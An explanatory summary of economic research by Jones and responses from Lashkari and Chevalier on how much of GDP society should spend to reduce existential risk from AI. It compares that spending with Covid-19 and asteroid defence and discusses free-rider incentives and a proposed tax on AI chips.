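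Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the risk in the main case were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, spending nothing would be best. The average partly reflects the ranges Jones chose, but he considers $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify.

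Whether AI raises the level or the growth rate of productivity makes little difference to this budget, which depends far more on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. When γ is 2, one extra percentage point of growth makes the future only about 1.5 percent more valuable, so it would raise the 1.8 percent estimate by less than 0.03 percentage points.

But the kind of gain does matter if society can still choose not to build the AI. Suppose the AI's only benefit is a 10 percent level effect, which justifies a risk of at most 0.69 percent. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would reduce a 1 percent risk to just below that cutoff, but the cost would outweigh the gain, so society would be better off without the AI.

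Jones supports his estimate by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Lashkari replies that Covid's deaths and the cost of preventing them were much clearer than they are for AI. He adds that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so society can't choose its safety budget and its use of AI separately.

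*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) uses asteroids as a closer comparison, since a large one could also kill everyone. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce the chance of a fatal impact over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million Americans, that reduction prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. Americans strongly support asteroid defence, so the low spending may reflect voters' difficulty in judging tiny probabilities rather than indifference to extinction.

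Another explanation is that preventing extinction benefits every country, including those that pay nothing. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores the risk can also profit from developing AI faster. AI companies have a similar incentive, since they bear only a small part of the harm a catastrophe would cause. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and spending the money on safety research.
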